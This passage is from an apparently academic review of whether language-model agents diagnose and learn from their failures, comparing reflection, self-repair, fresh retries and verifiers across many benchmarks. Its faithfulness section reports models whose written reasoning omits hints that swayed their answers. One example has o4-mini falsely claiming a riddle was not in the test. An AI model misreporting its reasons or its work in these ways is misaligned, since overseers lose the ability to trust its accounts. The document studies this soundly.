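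The formula therefore gives the highest score that independent retries could reach. A score above this ceiling means that something other than independent retrying contributed, but a lower score doesn't rule out useful diagnosis. DEPS exceeded the ceiling in three groups once it had no set limit, though its explanations may not have been the reason.

On complex tools, most of the excess came from the selector, since DEPS without it reached only 5.7%, barely above the ceiling.

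The agent also keeps whatever it has collected until the game ends. If a task has five steps and each works half the time, nine attempts from scratch would complete it in 25% of cases. An agent that resumed at the failed step on each of its nine attempts, without changing its plan, would complete it in 87%. Retrying the same plan can therefore easily exceed the ceiling when progress carries over.

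The starting rates are also uncertain, since a single success in 200 runs would give a rate of 0.5%. If the true rate was 1.5%, nine independent plans could reach 13%, which is about what DEPS achieved. We therefore can't tell from the rounds table whether the explanations helped.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

A better test gives both methods the same budget. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran one on short Python problems in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. In the repair condition, a model writes several programs and the scaffold runs them against the problem's tests. For each program that fails, the model reads the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a corrected version. In the baseline, the model uses the whole budget to write new programs from the original prompt. Both conditions use the same verifier, the full set of tests.

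GPT-4 gained little from repair on APPS, a set of interview and competition problems. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Its largest gain in any setting was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing overall, although its pass rate on the hardest problems rose by up to 34% relative to the baseline. Counting only programs favors repair because it ignores the tokens used to write explanations, but the trends were the same when the researchers counted tokens instead.

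Olausson and colleagues found that the problems a model repairs most reliably are also ones it can solve by starting over, which leaves repair little room to improve on extra attempts. They also found that, for the same amount of computation, generating varied first drafts works better than repairing the same draft many times, presumably because one of the drafts is more likely to be nearly right. In Reflexion's Rust ablation, the agent solved four more problems with written reflections than without them, but the ablation did not test writing fresh programs instead.

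They then improved the diagnosis but kept the same repairing model. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures, GPT-3.5 did better than it did with its own explanations or with fresh programs, at every budget. The same was true of Code Llama, a smaller open model, with explanations from either GPT model.

The researchers recruited 16 people to explain why 40 programs had failed. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% when it used the human ones. On competition problems, using the human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Seven of the human explanations expressed uncertainty, and none of GPT-4's did.

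This is the strongest evidence from 2023 that a diagnosis can help more than another attempt, and that the models of the time were not good at producing one. However, some of the people's explanations recommended a different algorithm, which gave GPT-4 part of the new plan as well as a diagnosis. The people rarely wrote code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution.

### Many guesses and a reliable check

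Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, went further and removed the diagnosis altogether. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle, with 100 instances of each:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks, and each action has preconditions.
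- Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

A sound verifier, a program that judges every answer correctly, checked the answers. In some conditions, GPT-4 received feedback that its last answer was wrong, either with or without the first error identified. In others, GPT-4 got no feedback, and the scaffold resent the original prompt until an answer passed. GPT-4 also criticized its own answers with no outside check. The conditions with feedback allowed up to 15 rounds.

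| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier: right or wrong | Verifier: first error | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the four puzzles, 25 guesses with no feedback did best. Fresh guesses also take less compute than rounds of feedback, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. To isolate the verifier's contribution, the researchers took 15 guesses and submitted the most common answer. This scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four puzzles, almost the same as a single guess, so the extra guesses helped little without a verifier to pick out the right one.

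These results also show that independent guesses can fall far below the ceiling. For graph coloring, a 16% success rate per guess would give 93% after 15 guesses if every graph were equally hard, but GPT-4 reached only 40%. It evidently colored some graphs easily and others almost never. On basic items, DEPS fell only seven points short of its ceiling with five rounds, which may well be better than blind retrying would have done.

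Blocksworld is an exception to the researchers' conclusion that re-prompting with a sound verifier keeps most of the benefit. When the verifier named the first error, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems, 19 percentage points more than with 15 fresh guesses, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The first error in a plan is often an action whose precondition is not met. A failed crafting step gives a Minecraft agent the same kind of feedback, so Blocksworld is the most relevant of the four puzzles here.

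In Mystery Blocksworld, the same feedback had no effect. The puzzle's logic was unchanged, but GPT-4 could no longer draw on facts about blocks and hands. Its scores there are so low that the comparison is rough, though the result fits what happened in Minecraft, where GPT-4's success depended on having the right name for an axe and DEPS's depended on having the right tool for mining a diamond.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran these tests, attributes the improvement to the verifier. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that a language model retrieves likely-looking answers from an imperfect memory of its training text, and that an external program has to certify them. He therefore recommends systems in which the model proposes plans and a sound verifier criticizes and accepts them. He warns that when a person prompts the model instead, they can steer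 it to an answer they already know without meaning to. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

Kambhampati also disputes a common argument for self-critique, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Checking is easier for many computational problems, but only if the system actually carries out the check. If a model retrieves its verdict in the same way as its answer, we have no reason to expect the verdict to be more reliable. GPT-4's verdicts were poor on some puzzles, and it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings.

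Kambhampati's account explains why a loop needs a good verifier, but not where the correct plans come from. A verifier can only accept a correct plan if the model proposes one, and on hard tasks the model rarely does so by luck. In Blocksworld, GPT-4's later plans improved when it was told the first error. The verifier had done the diagnosing, as Kambhampati would say, but GPT-4 still had to turn "this condition is not met" into a plan that met it. Choosing an action because it brings about a missing condition is a basic form of means-end reasoning. Anyone arguing that GPT-4 only retrieved the better plan would have to explain why it did so much more often when given the error message than when given the original problem.

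### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can improve an answer when nothing outside it indicates an error. (Jie Huang, the lead author, is not the Huang who led Inner Monologue.) They used school math problems, commonsense questions and HotPotQA. A model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

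In one version, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In the other version, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 41.8%, and GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

Even the gain in the first version is not evidence of diagnosis. The commonsense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two more guesses would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy to about 88%.

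The fall to 41.8% also needs careful interpretation, because asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that there are some. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 often switched from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo received a more neutral prompt stating that its answer might be correct or incorrect. Self-correction didn't help that model but did little harm. After two rounds, it got three fewer of 200 math questions right and two fewer of 200 commonsense questions.

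Jie Huang and colleagues describe two more cases where something else can be mistaken for self-correction. The first is debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on the math problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The second is a task of writing text under constraints, where an earlier method had gained from self-correction because its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt. When the researchers moved that description into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

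Studies of unaided self-correction are weak evidence against Inner Monologue, Voyager and DEPS, which all received outside feedback. When a step fails in Minecraft, for example, the agent doesn't have to judge whether it failed, only why. The studies do bear on agents that have to judge their own success, and on the Reflexion scores for HotPotQA, where the scaffold checked answers against the correct one. But outside feedback doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis, as GPT-4's faulty explanations of failed programs show.

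Newer models may also be better at finding their own mistakes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models often corrected the errors without any outside signal, including models without special training in writing long chains of reasoning. However, a planted error may stand out more than a model's own mistake, because the model did not choose that step.

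### Second attempts at an open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models from around early 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to supply trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed one correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not come from the existing test. In half the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for suitable existing riddles.

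Other language models graded the questions. The tested model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote advice to itself and tried again with that advice in the prompt. In a control condition, it was simply asked to replace the rejected questions.

On average, 23% of the questions were valid at first and 44% after the second attempt. By the independent-attempts formula, one blind retry would give at most 41%, so overall the models did about as well as if they had tried again without learning anything. When they invented questions, the valid share rose from 17% to 28%, below the ceiling of 31%. But when they searched for riddles, it rose from 29% to 60%, well above the ceiling of 49%, so something helped them on that task. It may only have been knowing which riddles to drop.

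Among second attempts that also failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the first. Random matching would have given 74.7%, because a few faults were very common. The difference of nearly 11 points could also arise because each model has its own habitual mistakes. Even so, a model that had understood its mistake should have repeated it less often than chance would predict. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, falsely stating that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification.

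Weatherhead and colleagues found that plain retrying did as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. The third kind, advice written as an explanation, did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant in six of the eight models when each was analyzed separately. With eight sessions per model, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The graders also agreed only moderately with human judges.

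### What recent agents gain from reflecting

An agent can also spend its budget on voting. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared ways of spending extra tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting from a plain ReAct agent. These are the average scores and tokens per task:

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | School math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
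| Majority vote of three attempts | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| One revision, no new tool calls | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |

Reflexion scored clearly higher than the other methods on FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims, but the scaffold gave only Reflexion the advantage of stopping as soon as its answer was correct. FEVER has only three possible answers, so an agent with this advantage that tried a different one each time would have scored 100% by the third attempt. Simhadri warns that the stop signal makes both Reflexion's scores and its token use optimistic. The comparison lacks a baseline in which the plain agent gets seven attempts and the same stop signal. On HotPotQA, voting came within two points of Reflexion without access to the correct answers,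 and used 40% fewer tokens.

The revision results are more favorable to self-correction than the results from 2023. In a second call, the model read its first attempt and revised it without access to the correct answers, which raised the math score by ten points and used 28% more tokens. But the first attempts were unusually weak. GPT-4 had scored 95.5% on problems from the same set in 2023, so the revision may have recovered accuracy lost by using the ReAct format.

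Agents can also think about failure before it happens. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman had Claude Haiku 4.5 prepare messy data files and required it to ask about hazards, such as missing records, before starting. Its average score rose by about 25%. They attribute most of the gain to this planning stage and more reliable formatting of the final answer, and only about 6% of it to the stage where the agent criticized and retried failed work.

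Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, tested planning and reflection separately in a version of Battleship with unreliable answers. A program that fired at the likeliest square won 27 of 54 games. With a planner that weighed how much each shot or question would reveal, it won 40 without using a language model. A version that could also revise its strategy when its predictions went wrong won 31 games with revision off, 30 with it on, and 29 when a small language model wrote the revisions.

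Those last three results are indistinguishable, so revision had no visible benefit, regardless of its source. The confidence intervals for the first two programs overlap slightly by Jung and Son's own figures, although they claim otherwise. A gap of 13 games is still unlikely to be luck. The small model was called on only 4.3% of turns, so this is a weak test of what a strong model could do. GPT-5 mini, playing without a planner, won 42 games.

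*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports tests in which language models set up fluid-flow simulations. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 106 of the 110 cases (96.4%) in the FoamBench benchmark, both with and without an instruction to reflect on its files. Shi and Zhang suggest that the model already rereads and checks its work without being told to.

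That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the possibility that reflecting doesn't help. Only four failed cases were left for the instruction to fix. The instruction also applied before the simulation ran, so it did not ask the model to diagnose a failure.

Their other experiment comes closer to that. The agent solved 71.8% of the cases with two runs of the simulation software per case, usually one to build the mesh and one to solve the equations, and 96.4% with up to ten runs. Shi and Zhang attribute the improvement to repair based on error messages, but they did not compare repair with fresh attempts, and some cases need more than two runs even when nothing goes wrong. Without tutorials for the software, the agent solved 80.9%, so knowledge mattered here too.

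If current models do diagnose failures unprompted, the 2023 ablations no longer work on them, because removing the instruction to reflect doesn't stop them from reflecting. An experimenter has to withhold the failed attempt and its error message instead. Bai and colleagues withheld both in VRL-Bench's blind retries, but they had also switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, where an unprompted diagnosis would most likely appear.

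## Whether the written explanation guides the next attempt

When an agent does better with a written reflection than without one, the reflection has helped, but not necessarily by explaining the failure. To find out what it contributed, one has to ask three separate questions about it:

- Is the diagnosis true?
- Does the next attempt follow it?
- Would the next attempt have gone differently without it?

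An agent can recover even if its explanation is wrong, ignored or unnecessary. In the DEPS diamond run, the explainer wrongly wrote that the agent had no crafting table, and the repair still worked. An agent may also write a correct diagnosis, ignore it and succeed by luck. Or it may follow a correct diagnosis when the error message in its prompt would have led it to the same repair.

### The mug and the desk lamp

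Shinn and colleagues print two attempts at a household task in which Reflexion had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first attempt, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held both a mug and the lamp. It took the mug and wrote that it needed to find a lamp, starting with desk 1. The command to go there produced "Nothing happens", presumably because the agent was already there. It then went to desk 2, where the game listed a clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but no lamp. The agent wrote that it had found the lamp, tried twice to use it, and failed.

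In its reflection, the agent wrote that it failed because it didn't look for the lamp before the mug. It also wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there next time.

The agent's diagnosis was false. Looking for the mug first did no harm, and the agent could have finished the task by switching on the lamp while it stood at desk 1 with the mug in hand. It failed because it walked away from the lamp and then hallucinated one on desk 2. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless accept the diagnosis, writing in their caption that the agent "recognizes" it should have started with the lamp.

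The second attempt followed only part of the reflection. The agent went straight to desk 1, as the reflection had planned, but there it wrote the same plan as before, to find and take a mug and then find and use a lamp. It took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded, even though the reflection had blamed that order for the earlier failure.

The reflection probably did make a difference, since the first attempt began with the drawers and the second went directly to the right desk. But a note saying "the mug and the lamp are on desk 1" would probably have worked as well. One could test this by running the second attempt many times with only that note, with only the advice about order, and with neither. Changing the note to name desk 2 would show whether the agent follows false information. We can't tell from one transcript how common such cases are, but this one shows that a successful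 second attempt is poor evidence that the diagnosis before it was correct.

### Explanations from other problems

Another test is to replace an explanation with one written about a different problem. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, did this while training Qwen3-8B. The model attempts a problem, learns the outcome and writes a few bullet points of diagnosis and advice. It then writes a fresh answer without seeing them. The training program scores each token of that answer by how much more likely the model would have been to write it with the reflection in its prompt:

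r_t = log π(a_t | p, x, a_{<t}) − log π(a_t | x, a_{<t})

Here a_t is the token, a_{<t} the tokens before it, x the problem, p the reflection and π the model's probability. Training makes tokens with higher scores more likely. The finished model works without reflections. The table shows its success rates on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, and on WebShop.

| Reflection used in training | AIME'24 | WebShop |
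|---|---|---|
| About the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| The same generic advice every time | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Only whether the attempt was correct | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| About the same problem, sentences reordered | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| About another problem, similar length | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| About the same problem, words scrambled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |

On AIME'24, a reflection about another problem raised the score by 0.7 points over no reflection, and a reflection about the right problem raised it by another 6.8. Those 6.8 points amount to only two of the 30 problems, but the same gap on WebShop was larger, at 8.9 points. The content of the reflections therefore mattered, since extra text can't account for the gain.

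An improvement after reflection doesn't show that the diagnosis mattered. Liu and colleagues give the example of a problem about the area of a triangle, where the matching reflection states the base and height and calculates that the area is 6. Because this reflection contains the solution, it would help even a model that had made no mistake. A better control would give hints about the same problem without mentioning the failed attempt.

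Two other results are puzzling. The first is that reordering the sentences removed most of the benefit, although all the advice was still there and still relevant. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs coherent reasoning, but the order of a few bullet points should not matter so much. The second is that the baseline without reflections improved from 45.0% to 65.8%. With no reflection, the two terms in the formula are the same and every token scores zero, so the model should learn nothing, and it is unclear what the baseline learned from.

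The experiment also measures what a model learns from reflections over many rounds of training, rather than whether it follows one on its next attempt. Liu and colleagues examined that more directly by having a language model rate 500 sampled reflections for helpfulness. Success on a new attempt rose by 34% on average after reflections with the top rating and by 5% after those with the two lowest ratings. But a model may write better reflections on problems it can nearly solve, where another try would often succeed anyway. Of the reflections that did not help, 35% misidentified the cause of the failure.

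### A diagnosis from the wrong picture

In *REFLEX*, Pan Wang (2026) alters the evidence behind the diagnosis instead. (Different Wangs led Voyager and DEPS.) REFLEX searches for a program that controls a simple machine, such as a pendulum. One call to a vision-language model, the Critic, receives a picture of how the current program behaved and writes a diagnosis, which covers what went wrong, the likely cause and a suggested fix. Another call, the Actor, reads the diagnosis and writes a new program. The Actor never sees the picture, so the picture can affect the new program only through the diagnosis.

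Wang compared four versions, over ten runs each, on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The table gives the average number of model calls before a program reached the target score, with standard errors.

| What the Critic received | Calls needed |
|---|---|
| The right picture | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 ± 2.6 |
| No Critic | 10.3 ± 3.3 |
| A picture of another program's behaviour | 14.7 ± 4.4 |

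The version with a blank picture is the best baseline, because it also uses calls on the Critic. The version with the right picture needed four fewer calls than this baseline, and in Wang's test on the whole course of the search, an advantage that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The version with the wrong picture needed about five more calls than the baseline. If the Actor had ignored the diagnoses, all three versions should have done equally well, so this is good evidence that the diagnosis guides the next program. The harm from the wrong picture is less certain than the benefit of the right one, because the standard errors are large and Wang reports no test of the difference between the wrong and blank pictures.

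However, the Actor reads the diagnosis, and REFLEX also uses it to look up code fragments that worked before, so some of the benefit may come from better fragments. The number of calls also depends heavily on the setup. In Wang's main comparison on the same task, REFLEX needed a median of 12 or 13 calls, more than twice the average here.

We also don't know how often the diagnoses were true, because Wang did not have people check them. The Critic sometimes misjudged which way the joints were moving when the two links overlapped in the picture. Every run reached the target, even with the wrong pictures. REFLEX tests each new program and keeps the best ones, so bad diagnoses delay success but don't prevent it.

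### Old reasoning about a new picture

An agent can also rely too much on what it wrote earlier. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested this with 16 vision-language models and 800 pairs of similar pictures, where the same question had a different answer for each picture. A model first reasoned about one picture, then received the other picture with its old reasoning and continued from a phrase that prompted it to reflect. Fan and colleagues used only pairs where the model could answer correctly for both pictures without any earlier text, so a wrong answer could not be explained by the question being too hard.

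Many models kept giving the old answer. To find out which part of the old reasoning was responsible, Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences that described the old picture or drew conclusions from it. This raised the rate of correct answers by 44 percentage points and lowered the rate of old answers by 63 points, compared with deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the stated final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. The models were therefore using the content of their earlier reasoning, rather than just repeating its conclusion.

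The phrase that prompted reflection seems to have had no effect. In four Qwen models, replacing it with a neutral continuation changed the results by less than one point. Preventing the new answer from drawing on the old reasoning at all did help. In five Qwen models, this raised correct answers from 35% to 54% and cut repeats of the old answer from 39% to 4%. A written request to look again, without the block, did not reliably improve results.

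Swapping the pictures makes this case artificial, since an agent's earlier observations are usually true of the same world. But Fan and colleagues also tested ordinary mistakes, with no change of picture, and fresh attempts worked clearly better than reflection. Four Qwen models corrected between 46% and 61% of their errors when they could not see their old reasoning, and between 21% and 42% when they could. The two models trained to reason at length corrected the smallest share of their errors when they could see it.

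These models had their old reasoning but no explanation of why it failed, so the result is stronger evidence against keeping a failed attempt in the prompt than against diagnosing the failure. Reflexion reduces this danger by replacing the full record with a short lesson, but the lesson may still repeat the false belief that caused the failure.

A model's old reasoning can still influence it after it corrects its answer. Fan and colleagues took cases where the model had corrected itself and deleted the supporting evidence from its new reasoning. The old answer came back in 69% of cases, compared with 7% when the model had never seen the old reasoning. The picture was available in both conditions.

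### What the thoughts in ReAct contribute

The ReAct prompt for Reflexion's household agent includes two solved example tasks with thoughts written between the actions. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed these examples and measured success on ALFWorld. In one version, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath. In another, they added actions that fail, such as putting down a bottle the agent isn't holding. A further version also explained each failure.

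| Model | No thoughts | Original ReAct | Placebo | Failures shown | Failures shown and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 41.0% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | not tested | 23.3% | 36.6% | 50.0% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.6% | 60.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 30.0% |

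All five models did worse with examples that explained the failures than with examples that only showed them. The difference was negligible for the two GPT-3.5 models, but for the newer GPT-4 and Claude Opus it was 23 percentage points, or 14 of 60 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success. That fits the GPT-4 results, where the placebo did better than real thoughts, but not the results for Claude Opus, whose success rate fell from 56.6% to 30.0% with the placebo. Their WebShop results are inconclusive because no model succeeded in more than 8% of tasks under any condition.

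The similarity between the examples and the task mattered far more. When both examples came from a different kind of household task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did just as badly when the examples used synonyms for the objects, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". These models seem to have copied the pattern of the examples more than they reasoned about the household. This makes it more likely that the tomato example in the DEPS prompt explains some of DEPS's success at cooling a tomato.

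However, Bhambri and colleagues varied explanations that people had written into the examples. A model's own diagnosis of a failure it has just had may be more useful, as Reflexion's question-answering test suggests. The models tested are also several generations old.

### Whether models state their real reasons

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

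How much this counts against the reasoning text is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Leaving out one cause is different from stating a false one. If a hint makes a model look harder at one option and it then finds a sound argument for that option, the argument may be part of why the model chose it. The case against the reasoning text is stronger if the model settles on its answer before writing any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies. The equivalent in an agent would be a new plan that was already fixed when the model began to explain the failure, so that changing the explanation would not change the plan.

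*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines divergence between what models write while thinking and what they write in their answers. This matters for agents that store their lessons, because a scaffold usually saves only the answer. If the true cause of a failure appears only in the thinking, the next attempt starts without it.

An explanation can be useful to the next attempt without being faithful in this sense. An agent could correctly explain why an action failed even if it were wrong about why it chose that action. Reflexion's self-reflection model reads a record of what the agent did, much as an outside observer would, and in DEPS one model explains the failure of another model's plan. In both systems, the explaining model can produce a good diagnosis without reporting its own inner workings.

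### People also misreport their reasons

It would be unfair to deny agents means-end reasoning just because their explanations are unreliable. People's explanations are often unreliable too, and we still credit people with means-end reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced their choice.

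This reply is right that a false explanation doesn't rule out means-end reasoning. Rats pass devaluation tests without explaining anything, and an artificial agent that passed one would also deserve to be credited with means-end reasoning, whatever it wrote about its failures.

But the reply also weakens the case for means-end reasoning in these agents. Anyone who excuses the desk-lamp reflection on the grounds that written reasons are a poor guide to what causes an agent's actions can't then cite a more convincing reflection as proof that an agent found its new means through a diagnosis.

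The shopper explains the choice after making it, and the explanation may never affect another choice. In Reflexion, the diagnosis is part of what the agent has to work with on its next attempt, so a false one can affect what it does. If the mug and the lamp had been on different desks, the advice to find the lamp first would have changed the order in which the agent looked for things without correcting its habit of walking away from what it needed.

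## Choosing between repeating a step, changing route and stopping

An agent's written explanation of a failure may be false, and the agent may ignore it, so what the agent does next is better evidence of means-end reasoning. It can repeat the step, try another route or stop, and the right choice depends on the fault. The agent should resend a request if the server is briefly overloaded, but if the service has closed for good, it should look for another one and stop if there is none.

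A loop that keeps retrying until it receives a stop signal works well when a server is overloaded but badly when a service has closed. An agent that chooses actions for what it expects them to achieve should treat the two cases differently. Inner Monologue mixed both kinds of fault in its kitchen disturbances, so we can't tell from its success rates whether the robot distinguished between them.

The first failure may look the same in both cases, so telling them apart can take a few retries. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary, and a retry works half the time when the fault is temporary. After n failed retries, the probability that the fault is temporary is

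P(temporary | n failed retries) = 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a failed step can work at all, and that if it can, each retry succeeds half the time. The chance that the step can work falls to 50% after two failed retries and 20% after four, so the chance that the next retry succeeds falls from 40% to 10%. A sensible agent retries at first and changes route once another route looks more promising than one more retry.

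### Temporary and permanent faults in ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Woo and colleagues later tried out their error format. It has 270 simulated tools, such as a weather lookup and a flight booking service, and 400 tasks that each need a chain of tool calls. The tasks come in four structures, with 100 tasks in each:

- C1 tasks have a single route with no alternatives.
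- C2 tasks include a step where one tool can stand in for another, or for several tools that do the same job together.
- C3 tasks include a step that the agent can carry out through either of two separate series of tools.
- C4 tasks are longer, contain at least two such steps and have six valid routes on average.

Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults:

| | Temporary (first call only) | Permanent (every call) |
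|---|---|---|
| Visible | An error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | An error such as "Tool Permanently Removed" |
| Hidden | Normal-looking output with impossible contents, such as a negative price | The same |

When several tools can do a step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others work normally. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault by luck, and tasks in C2 to C4 always have another route. A C1 task with a permanent fault has no other route, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

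In one C3 task, the tool that fetches a weather alert returns an error. If the fault is temporary, the quickest recovery is to repeat the call. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the successful model did this, while the failing model neither retried enough nor tried the other tools. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to get the alert through the other series of tools, but the failing model stayed with the broken tool.

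An agent that always retried would pass the temporary version of this task and fail the permanent one. But an agent that always switched tools would pass both without telling the faults apart. It would fail only on C1 tasks, where there is no other tool and a temporary fault calls for a retry.

An agent can handle every visible fault in ToolMaze with one fixed rule, which is to repeat the call once, switch to a replacement tool if the retry fails, and stop if there is no replacement. Temporary faults affect only the first call, so a failed retry shows that the fault is permanent. A short program could follow this rule if it were given a list of which tools can replace which. A high score would therefore not prove that an agent reasons about means, although the agent would still have to work out the replacements itself.

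### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu and colleagues measure recovery separately from success on the whole task. Their recovery rate is the share of recovered runs among those where the agent encountered the fault. A run counts as recovered if the agent retried after a temporary fault, took a valid alternative, or stopped when no route remained.

The recovery cost penalizes wasted calls. For a run that met the fault, it is

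cost = 1 − (c* / max(c, c*)) × success

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and success is 1 or 0. An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5, and an agent that failed has a cost of 1.

The average cost can mislead because a run that never reached the fault counts as zero. On C3 tasks with a hidden permanent fault, Qwen3.5-397B recovered in no runs and had an average cost of 73%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered in 7% of runs and had an average cost of 94%. Qwen's average is lower only because more than a quarter of its runs went wrong before they reached the fault.

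### What the models did

The table shows task success for six of the nine models, averaged over the four structures. In the fault columns, the figure before the arrow is from a standard prompt, and the figure after it is from a prompt that warned the agent about tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
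| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% → 71.3% | 34.8% → 46.8% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 9.8% → 19.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% → 66.3% | 32.5% → 37.0% | 8.0% → 14.8% | 8.5% → 17.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |
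| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% → 48.8% | 18.8% → 24.0% | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% |

Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of the visible temporary faults they met but only 38% of the visible permanent ones. A simple loop of retries would also do better on temporary faults. The error messages mostly made the diagnosis obvious, since a model that reads "Tool Permanently Removed" hardly has to infer that retrying is useless. The models had more trouble finding an alternative or accepting that there was none.

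The hidden faults provide less evidence about this choice. An agent has to notice a failure before it can choose how to respond, and most models used the corrupted data as if it were correct.

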